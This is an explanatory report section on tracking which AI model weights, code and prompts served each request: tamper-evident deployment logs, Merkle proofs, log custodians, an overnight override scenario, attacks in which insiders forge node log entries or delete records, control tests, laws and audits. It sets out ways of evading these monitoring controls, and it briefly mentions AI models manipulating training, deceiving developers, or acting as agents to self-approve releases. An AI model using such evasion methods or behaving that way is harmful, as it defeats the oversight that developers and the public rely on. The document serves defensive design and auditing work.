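Reviewers should look at unnecessary overrides as well as suspicious ones. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that its commercial product logs every override, even when the software would have passed the normal checks. The unnecessary overrides reveal engineers who use them as a shortcut. If there are many, the normal approval process is probably too slow, and the developer should fix it before people start ignoring the alerts.

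## Logging which model served where and when

After an incident, an investigator has to find out which weights, code and system prompt answered a particular request, and who put them on the server that answered it. The admission gate writes a signed record of each decision, but those records are of little use scattered across 1,000 machines. A deployment log collects them in one place and in order.

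### The fields

These sample entries follow one node in the second cloud over three days.

| Field | Node restarts | Node stops | Someone tries a withdrawn release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 5302 | 5417 | 5418 |
| Time | 20 June, 04:17:09 | 23 June, 11:40:52 | 23 June, 11:52:30 |
| Recorded by | Gate | Request router | Gate |
| Event | Load | Unload | Load |
| Node | 731 | 731 | 731 |
| Release manifest | 52d8 | 52d8 | 0b6c |
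| Approval | Promotion 118 | | Promotion 104 |
| Gate decision | Allow | | Refuse, not on the release list |
| Override | None | None | None |
| Hash of previous entry | c40e | 91b3 | 2f7a |

Suppose a user complains about an answer she received on 21 June at 14:03. The investigator works backwards:

1. The request router, the system that distributes users' requests, has a record that her request went to node 731.
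2. That node's last load before 14:03 is entry 5302, and it didn't unload until entry 5417.
3. Manifest 52d8 lists the weights, 7be2, along with the serving code and the system prompt.
4. Promotion 118 identifies the engineer who asked for the release and the two reviewers who approved it.

The second step depends on unload times, because without them nobody could tell whether a node was still serving or had crashed an hour earlier. The node also needs a new log entry when it switches to a manifest with a reworded prompt, even though it doesn't reload any weights.

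A log that listed only the weights would miss many real faults. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours after Anthropic upgraded its inference stack, the software that runs the model. The software developer Simon Willison, in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), noted that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The list of weights would therefore have looked the same throughout.

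Even the full manifest can omit the cause of a quality problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in its coding agent, none of which affected its API servers. One lowered the default reasoning level, one had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of answers. The developer should therefore also record, with each request, the version of the program that sent it and the settings it requested.

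### Making tampering evident

An insider who has loaded the wrong model has an obvious reason to edit the log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

chain hash n = H(entry n, chain hash n − 1)

Changing entry 5302 changes its hash and every later one, so the latest hash no longer matches. A chain's weakness is that proving one entry to an outsider can take a lot of data. If all 1,000 nodes load the model once a day, rather than the 2% a day assumed earlier, the log grows by 365,000 entries a year. To prove that the first of them is still in the log, the developer would have to hand over the hashes of all the later ones, nearly 12 MB.

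A Merkle tree built over the entries makes that proof tiny. Take a log of eight entries, in which h34 means the hash of h3 and h4 together:

```
root = H(h1234, h5678)

Inclusion proof: entry 3 is in the log
  supplied:  h4, h12, h5678
  compute:   h34   = H(h3, h4)
             h1234 = H(h12, h34)
             root  = H(h1234, h5678)   compare with the signed root

Consistency proof: the log only grew from 4 entries to 8
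  kept from yesterday:  h1234
  supplied:             h5678
  compute:              root = H(h1234, h5678)   compare with today's root
```

The inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree above the entries. A tree with 365,000 entries needs 19 levels, because 18 levels hold at most 262,144 entries and 19 hold up to 524,288. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 608 bytes.

The consistency proof detects changes to old entries. If somebody altered entry 3 overnight, the root of the first four entries would no longer be h1234, and the log's operator couldn't find a value for h5678 that combines with yesterday's h1234 to produce today's root. For the year's log, this proof takes at most 20 hashes. Sigstore's public log works the same way.

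Neither proof shows that an entry is true or that the log is complete, because a false entry still gets a valid inclusion proof and an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the tree.

### Who keeps the log head

The log regularly signs a log head, a short statement of its size, its root and the time. Its operators control the signing key, so they could delete an entry, rebuild the tree, sign a new head and produce valid proofs for the new version. They could also show one history to the security team and another to an auditor. Only someone who has kept an earlier head, or who compares heads with another holder, would notice.

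At least one of those people has to work outside the operations team, because a copy doesn't protect against the log's administrators if they can overwrite it. Internal audit is a good choice if it reports to a different executive. An outside custodian is better protected from pressure by the company's leadership. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators with about the same access to internal systems and data as its own risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could receive log heads automatically.

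If the log publishes a head every hour on the hour, an administrator can rewrite any entry made since the last one. Before the 03:00 head, they could erase all record of an incident that ran from 02:14 to 02:54. Publishing a head every five minutes shortens that window to five minutes. At about 200 bytes each, a year of these heads takes up roughly 21 MB.

A custodian can detect that a log entry has been deleted but can't restore it. To help prevent deletions, control AU-9(5) in NIST's SP 800-53 requires two authorised people to agree before anyone moves or deletes the audit records an organisation selects. NIST doesn't include this control, or dual authorisation for system changes, in any of its standard sets, so a developer has to choose to adopt it. The rule should cover storage settings as well as the delete command, because an administrator could otherwise have records deleted automatically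 by shortening the retention period from two years to one day.

Some deletion is legitimate, for example when a retention period ends. The developer can then erase an entry's contents and keep its 32-byte hash, so every other proof still works. Each entry should include a random number from the start, because otherwise somebody could recover an erased name by hashing a list of employees and looking for a match.

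### Forty minutes at night

Suppose that at 02:05 on 9 July an engineer reports that nodes in the second cloud keep failing to load 52d8, and asks for an emergency override. A colleague from another team, woken by the call, adds the second key. The request specifies manifest e91b, a candidate that is already signed and on the release list because the team plans a trial the next day. Its safety tests aren't finished and nobody has approved it. The override waives both requirements, so 50 nodes load e91b and serve it to users from 02:14 to 02:54.

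Every minute a program compares the approved digests with the ones in the latest load entries.

| Second cloud at 02:15 | Manifest |
|---|---|
| Approved | 52d8 on all 500 nodes |
| Observed | 52d8 on 450 nodes, e91b on 50 |

The mismatch raises an alarm a minute after the nodes start serving. The alarm should fire even though a valid override explains the mismatch, because someone with two stolen keys could produce an equally valid override. The engineer on duty spends the remaining time reaching the two key holders and returning the nodes to 52d8. Without the comparison, e91b could have run until someone reviewed the override the next working day, or until the override reached its twelve-hour limit.

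Investigators can then use the log to estimate how many requests were affected. If each node answers 100,000 requests a day, 50 nodes answered about 139,000 in those 40 minutes. The investigators can list those requests from the router's records, test e91b on a sample of them and decide whom to warn. They also know who held the two keys, but they still have to ask whether the engineer picked e91b by mistake.

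### When the node writes its own record

Now suppose the attacker skips the override. They have administrator rights on the 50 nodes, which are the only source of load entries, so they can make the nodes load e91b and report 52d8. The approved and observed digests match, so no alarm sounds, and there is no override entry. The Merkle tree preserves the 50 false entries, and even an outside custodian with every log head would find nothing wrong.

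The developer needs records from systems that the node's administrators don't control.

| Recorder | What it sees | How the attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The node | Everything | Write a false entry |
| The service that issues certificates | The digest the node claims, and its hardware measurement if it has one | Claim 52d8, on nodes without isolated hardware |
| Storage | Which files the node read, and when | Bring the weights in by another route |
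| Request router | Which node answered which request | Take over the router as well |
| Rerun of sampled answers | Whether the answers fit the approved weights | Use a model that differs only slightly |

Storage records would probably expose this attack, since 50 nodes would each have read 400 GB from the wrong folder. Rerunning one request in 10,000 would test these nodes about 14 times in the 40 minutes.

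An attacker may also swap the model without adding a log entry, so that the nodes' old entries for 52d8 stay in place and look correct. To keep a missing entry from going unnoticed, the certificate service can refuse to issue a certificate until the log has returned a signed receipt for the load. A node that restarts without an entry then receives no user traffic. Certificates should expire within hours, so that a node that swaps its model without restarting soon needs a new one. If the log fails, new nodes can't join the fleet, so the developer should run a second copy of the log in the other cloud.

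### Three faults at Anthropic

In late summer 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic had to reconstruct what it had served. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure faults, none caused by an attack, in a service that runs on chips from three manufacturers.

| Fault | What went wrong | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
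| Routing | From 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version that could take in longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | From 25 August, a wrong setting on Google's chips sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
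| Compiler | In late August, new code exposed an old bug that could drop the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The routing fault's effects were uneven, which the overall percentages don't show. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's.

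The routing fault ran for 24 days before a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent changes in its systems. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed inconsistent.

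The diagnosis also kept changing. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults on 9 September, both resolved. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models, and the final account on 17 September listed three faults. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution.

A deployment log joined to the router's records would probably have exposed the routing fault early. Engineers could have searched for Sonnet 4 requests that reached nodes with a different configuration, without reading any conversations. There should have been none, but 0.8% of requests were misrouted. The other two faults are harder to detect because the nodes were running the software Anthropic intended. For those, engineers could have used the log to compare the dates of changes to each model and platform with the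 dates of the complaints.

Anthropic responded mostly by improving how it measured quality. It built more sensitive evaluations, said it would run them continuously on its production systems, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler fault with an exact one and promised better tools for investigating users' reports. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the company seemed to lack basic unit tests and was relying on evaluations instead. That criticism is fair for the compiler bug, but a unit test of the model code wouldn't have found requests going to the wrong servers.

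The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that, while the faults lasted, some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or secretly changing the models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, but outsiders had only its word for that. If an independent custodian had held the log heads, the company could have let an auditor check the relevant entries.

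The Claude Code complaints of 2026 suggest that such reconstructions remain slow. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Two unrelated experiments, one running only on internal servers, masked it when engineers tried to reproduce it. Anthropic has since built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

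### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic aims to have central, AI-searched records of its critical development work by 1 January 2027, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Its stated reasons include preventing theft and sabotage and making sure that nobody, including an AI model, has manipulated training.

The published roadmap describes "moving toward" this state, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists achieving it among the company's plans for models that can automate research.

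Progress on this goal is hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October, it reported on several other goals but not this one, and the goal's wording and date were the same as in May. The public roadmap leaves out some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so the work may be further along than it looks. Some of the needed systems already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers automated monitoring of how the company uses its models internally, including during training and evaluations.

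The goal concerns model development, and its public wording doesn't mention the servers that answer customers. An investigator couldn't use a record of who changed the training code to find out what node 731 was running on 21 June. The training records and serving logs should share digests, so that investigators can trace an answer a user received back to the training run.

### Surveillance, volume, false alarms and secrecy

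Employees may object that such records are a way of watching them. A deployment log is easy to defend against this objection because it covers only actions on production servers, not messages or working hours. Central records of all critical development work would cover much more of what employees do, and an executive could search them to find out who had complained to the board. To reduce the objection, the developer can replace names with codes, keep the key in another department, and log every search. The channel for reporting misconduct should stay out of the records altogether. Even with these measures, people who know that software processes everything they do may become more careful about what they write down.

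Log volume is a fairly small problem for deployment. At 1 KB per entry, 365,000 entries a year take up 365 MB. A record of which node answered each request is larger. If 1,000 nodes each answer 100,000 requests a day, at 100 bytes per request, the record grows by 10 GB a day, or about 3.7 TB a year, roughly the size of nine copies of the 400 GB model. Complete records of development work would be far bigger, which is one reason to have AI read them.

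False alarms are a more serious objection to AI analysis. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 development events a day and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. The security team gets 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, and perhaps one real case among them. Comparing digests produces far fewer because two digests either match or don't. Late entries and rollouts, when both the old and new manifests are legitimate, can still cause false alarms, but the program can allow for them with exact rules. A developer should therefore have digest mismatches alert someone immediately, even at night, and use the AI's flags to decide what people read first the next day.

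A monitor that finds nothing can also be hard to keep running. Anthropic checked a sample of its later-stage training data against the published principles for Claude's behaviour, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. Finding nothing is a reasonable basis for stopping if the aim is to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is a weaker reason to drop a check against sabotage, which may happen once in several years.

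A company has good reason to keep the log private, because the entries would show competitors how many servers a model needs and when a new one is in trials, and would show attackers which nodes run old software. The company can still give log heads to a custodian, because a root hash reveals nothing about the entries. Each head also includes the log's size, which reveals how fast the log grows, but the company can hide this by adding dummy entries at a steady rate. Someone outside the company still has to read some of the entries to find out whether they are true. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could pick 100 loads at random and compare each with the records of the storage system and the router.

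## Testing the controls and meeting outside requirements

The surest way to find out whether a control works is to try to bypass it. An auditor or board member who has to vouch for these controls can learn little from the written policy. In May 2025, an unreviewed prompt reached xAI's users even though the company required prompts to be reviewed.

### Six attempts to break the rules

The tester needs written permission and a few nodes in each cloud that run the production gate but receive no user requests. The tester should not belong to the teams that run the gate, the approval system or the log. Only a few managers should know the test date, so that the engineers on duty respond to the alarms as they would to real ones.

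| Attempt | What should happen | Which record should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an unsigned model | The approval system returns the request before any reviewer sees it. If the tester enters the manifest directly in a node's configuration, the gate refuses it | A signed refusal that gives the missing signature as the reason, and an alarm |
| Change one byte of a weight file after approval | The node finds the mismatch, erases the weights and stays out of service | A refusal with the file's name, the expected digest and the digest found |
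| Approve one's own request | The approval system rejects the signature, and the request still needs two approvals | The rejected approval, with the name of the person responsible for the account |
| Reuse the approvals of promotion 118, which expired on 7 March, for a new rollout of 52d8 | The deployment service refuses to start | A refused rollout, with the expiry date and the earlier use |
| Load an unapproved candidate with the emergency override | The nodes load it after two people use their keys, an alarm sounds within a minute, and the nodes lose their certificates after twelve hours | An override entry with both key holders and one manifest, a load entry for each node, and a written review the next working day |
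| Delete an entry from a copy of the log | The software refuses a lone administrator. If the administrator removes the entry from storage directly, the next consistency check fails | A failed check in the custodian's own records, since the administrator may control the log's |

Each test load that the gate should refuse needs to be paired with one that should succeed. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a failure to reach the storage for the gate refusing an unsigned model. The tester should therefore load 52d8 on the same node before trying the bad version. An ordinary restart on 52d8 must also still work after the approvals expire.

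Engineers are most likely to have thought of the simplest form of each attempt, so testers should also try variations. After changing a file in cloud storage, the tester should change the copy on a node's own disk. Kliukovkin's restarts from a local copy were too quick to include a fresh hash, so a gate could catch the first change and miss the second. The tester should also repeat the self-approval test from another account belonging to the requester, or from an AI agent that works for them. This will succeed if the system compares account names instead of people.

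The tester should try to use the override with a single key and then with an altered file, and the gate should refuse both. One override should run its full twelve hours to check that the time limit works. The tester should also try to delete entries and shorten the retention period on a copy of the log with the same software and permissions as the real one, since deleting real entries would destroy evidence.

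A handful of nodes says little about a fleet. If a share q of the nodes lacks a working gate, the chance that 30 randomly chosen nodes all refuse a bad model is

(1 − q)^30

If 9.5% of nodes were unguarded, there would still be a 5% chance that 30 randomly chosen nodes all refused, so 30 refusals are compatible with about 95 unguarded nodes out of 1,000. The developer can do better by sending every node a small unsigned test manifest whenever it joins the fleet, and withholding the certificate from any node that accepts the manifest. This finds misconfigured nodes but not ones under an attacker's control, which can pretend to refuse.

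### Four measures for the time between tests

The table gives invented figures for July, when 50 nodes in the running example served the unapproved manifest e91b for 40 minutes.

| Measure | Formula | July |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Serving nodes whose loaded digest matches an approved manifest ÷ all serving nodes | 95% at worst, 99.996% on average |
| Overrides per month | Number of overrides, leaving out tests | 3 |
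| Complete provenance | Manifests that went live with every required provenance statement and test report ÷ all manifests that went live | 12 of 13, or 92% |
| Time to answer "what was running?" | Time of the answer − time of the question | Median 6 minutes, longest 3 hours |

The average coverage looks excellent because the incident took up only 2,000 of the month's 44.6 million node-minutes. A developer that publishes only the average can hide almost any short incident, so it should also report the worst minute. The number of serving nodes should come from the request router. If it came from the nodes' own load entries, a node that never wrote one would drop out of the calculation instead of counting as a failure.

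If two of the three overrides loaded manifests that would have passed the normal checks, that is a sign that normal approval is too slow. Zero overrides would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the month was quiet or that people found a way around the controls that leaves no entry. If managers reward low override counts, the counts will fall, but partly because engineers let an outage run or quietly edit a configuration file.

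The twelve manifests that went through the gate all had complete evidence, because the gate rejects any that don't. The thirteenth, e91b, went live before its safety tests were finished. If the developer counted only normal promotions, it would score 100% every month, regardless of what went live through the override.

For the last measure, the tester picks ten past requests at random and asks for the manifest of the model that answered each one and the names of the people who approved it. In the example, the answer that took three hours was for a request whose router records the second cloud had already moved to an archive. Three hours is fast enough for handling a user's complaint but too slow for an engineer who has to decide which nodes to shut down during an attack.

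### RAND, NIST and the auditors' standards

Several published standards list controls to check. Most were developed out of concern about stolen secrets or faulty software, so an organization that does well on one may have done almost nothing to address model tampering.

| Yardstick | Does the fleet run the right model? | Who approved the release? | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Only indirectly, through limits on access | Only indirectly | Main subject |
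| RAND's deployment guide | Mentions altered weights, but has no control that checks for them | No | Main subject |
| NIST's secure development framework | Yes, for software and, in a companion for AI, for weights | Review of code | Partly |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Main subject | Mostly limits on access | Partly |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | If the company includes it in the audit | Yes, for the changes the audit covers | If the company includes it |

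*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker. Level 1 corresponds to amateurs, level 3 to criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels measure how hard the weights are to steal. Some of the same protections also hinder tampering, but a company could reach a high level without ever comparing the model it serves with the approved one.

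The deployment part of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has six controls for model weights. Two restrict access, one keeps weights off local devices, and three concern encryption. The report lists theft among the threats that each control reduces. Its introduction recommends "version monitoring", but none of the six controls provides it. One control is meant to ensure integrity by encrypting stored weights. This stops an outsider without the key from producing a useful substitute, but an insider who can use the key can encrypt a different model just as easily.

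NIST's Secure Software Development Framework includes practices for protecting code from tampering, letting recipients verify a release and keeping provenance data. A 2024 companion for AI extends the protection against tampering to model weights. The framework calls for people to review code, but it doesn't require two people to approve a release.

Of these standards, the Coalition for Secure AI's deals most directly with dishonest employees. The coalition warns that poor storage permissions or missing signatures could let a malicious insider alter weights and affect many applications without anyone noticing. It asks for signed checkpoints and tamper-evident logs.

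Unlike the others, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 involve an outside auditor. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with a general set of criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing security risks. Both include change management, which could cover model promotions. But the company describes the system under audit, and the auditor may sample only code deployments. Readers of such a report should check whether the system description covers the weight storage, the release manifest and the gate, and whether the sample included any promotions.

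Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it held SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) and a cloud security certification. Outside auditors had also reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. A design review can identify missing controls but can't show whether engineers routinely bypass existing ones.

### What governments require

Governments mostly ask developers to describe their protections and then hold them to the description.

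| Source | On tampering | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer | None | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | The same | Yearly independent audit | Act in force 1 January 2027, published framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Security against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, including by insiders | Left partly to the company | Published July 2025, voluntary |
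| White House accord | Not mentioned as such | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Minimum control standards by 31 January 2027, voluntary |

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework has to cover protection of unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties", so a developer can't leave out its own staff. The law doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading includes models that customers use through the developer's servers, because the weights stay private, but a company could argue that the word covers only models it hasn't launched.

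The reporting duty is much narrower. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other events also count as critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk. If an insider swapped in a model that leaked customers' secrets, the developer would probably not have to report it.

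An earlier draft of the law would have required yearly third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law does not include the audits, and a later analysis for the California Legislature shows that the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to use the same basic template. Illinois added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the parts most relevant to tampering start a year later. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency agency that lists its identity, offices, owners and contacts, but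 not its controls. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but both states use the same narrow definition of an incident.

From 2028 the auditor will check whether the developer meets its duties, including following its published framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and any material deviations. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

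The auditor judges the developer against a framework the developer wrote. If a company promises that "no model runs without two approvals of its exact digest," the auditor can test that promise and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is too vague for either, so both states' laws give companies a reason to use vague wording. Regulators could correct this by asking for the results of specific tests, such as the six above.

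Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitment requires signatories to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they aim to withstand, including insiders. The commitment covers unauthorised release, access and theft. Limiting access also makes tampering harder, but a signatory could meet the commitment's wording without checking what its servers load.

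In the United States, the federal commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no legal requirement, but President Trump called it morally binding.

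On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

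The accord's controls concern what models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could test all of these on a model other than the one in production. The companies are writing their minimum standards now, so this is an easy time to require that every monitoring result include the digest of the model it describes.

### What the developers publish

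METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All except the policy from Naver, a South Korean company, covered the security of model weights, and all twelve covered accountability in some form. The policies' security commitments focus on preventing increasingly sophisticated attackers from stealing the weights.

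The companies' own technical documents have more detail. The table shows what three of the companies have published about the controls in the running example.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed artifacts | Signed code changes, and a build pipeline that verifies signatures under SLSA | None known | Signed provenance for models, in progress in 2024 |
| More than one person | Access to weights and some code changes | Access to weights and infrastructure code | Code and configuration for production |
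| Approval of a release by digest | None known | None known | None known for models |
| Check at loading time | Required of cloud partners as "integrity verification"; prototype that checks outputs | None known | Yes for software; a stated aim for models |
| Number of overrides or exceptions | Admits exceptions, gives no number | None known | Describes the override, gives no number |
| Results of tests like the six above | None known | None known | None known |

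Google has published the most complete design, and Anthropic has published the most about which controls it had in use by a given date. Anthropic reported that its ASL-3 work included more than 100 new controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. These figures measure effort, and neither company has published figures for coverage or time to answer, which would measure results.

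Other developers publish less on this subject. NVIDIA signs the models it distributes, but its customers run them. xAI promised checks on prompt changes after its 2025 failures but hasn't shown how they work. A company with an empty cell may still have the control, but a customer or legislator has no way to find out.

### Secrecy and checkable claims

Companies have a serious reason to disclose little about these controls. An attacker can use a description of the gate to choose which system to take over first. An override count could show that engineers often work around the rules, and a list of failed tests exposes weaknesses that haven't been fixed. Both state laws allow for these risks by letting a developer redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of information removed, explains why, and keeps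 the original for five years.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker when the attacker is an insider. An engineer who maintains the deployment service already knows the order of the checks and who holds the override keys. Secrecy keeps these details from outsiders, but they usually need an insider's account anyway and can read the internal documentation once they have one. Good security design also assumes that attackers know how a system works, and relies on keys they don't have. If publishing the rule "two approvals, neither from the requester" would make an attack possible, the rule was already inadequate.

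The federal government is having the same dispute about its own process. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration had not published the framework by early September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates of AI policy in the public interest, urged the president that month to release it. Some test methods should probably stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But if the criteria are secret too, the public learns almost nothing from a company's statement that its model went through the review.

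A developer can wait a quarter and then publish its approval rule, the list of attempts, the date of the last test and the four measures without helping an attacker, because they contain no names or addresses. It can withhold unfixed weaknesses and the names of key holders and systems from the public but show them to an auditor. The public must then rely on the auditor, whom the developer picks and pays. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but a company could still choose a lenient auditor for the next year.

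### The case for internal audit

An approval gate can fail between an outside auditor's visits, which is the main argument for a permanent internal audit team. Such a team checks a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run them. Listed companies and banks usually have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that AI developers need one too. They found that outside checks of these companies mostly cover security certificates or narrow technical questions, such as whether a model has dangerous abilities. They found little evidence that anyone independent checks whether a company follows its own safety framework.

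Audits fall into three groups by subject. Audits of a model's behaviour cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of the systems around the model, including access controls, logging and weight protection, are intermediate in cost, delay and how long they stay current, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. Audits of governance, including release gates and override controls, are the cheapest and stay current longest. The controls in the running example fall into the two cheaper groups. That makes the approval gate a good first subject for a new audit team that can't yet judge a model's alignment.

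Gomez and colleagues also note that auditors can judge more when they can read logs, code and evaluations, but that this access gives thieves another way in. They suggest tiered access, secure rooms and permissions that expire. Provenance controls reduce the problem because an auditor can compare digests, signatures and log entries without opening the weights.

For staffing, they favour a chief audit executive inside the company, with outside specialists for particular jobs. In the running example, such a team could run the six attempts twice a year and after every change to the gate, hold the log heads, and give the board the four measures. It must never approve a promotion or hold an override key, because it would then be auditing its own work. The EU code allows this arrangement because it requires signatories to assign someone to assess their risk management and report to the board or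 its equivalent, but lets them decide who.

The study is a design exercise that was not tested at an AI company, and it acknowledges problems raised in an earlier analysis by Schuett: audits slow down companies that release models every few months, few people have the right skills, and real independence is difficult in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The skills shortage matters least here, because trying to load an unsigned model takes no knowledge of machine learning. Independence matters most, because a chief executive who can dismiss the head of audit can also end an awkward investigation. The board's independent committee should therefore hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. The White House accord already calls for its signatories to have such a committee.
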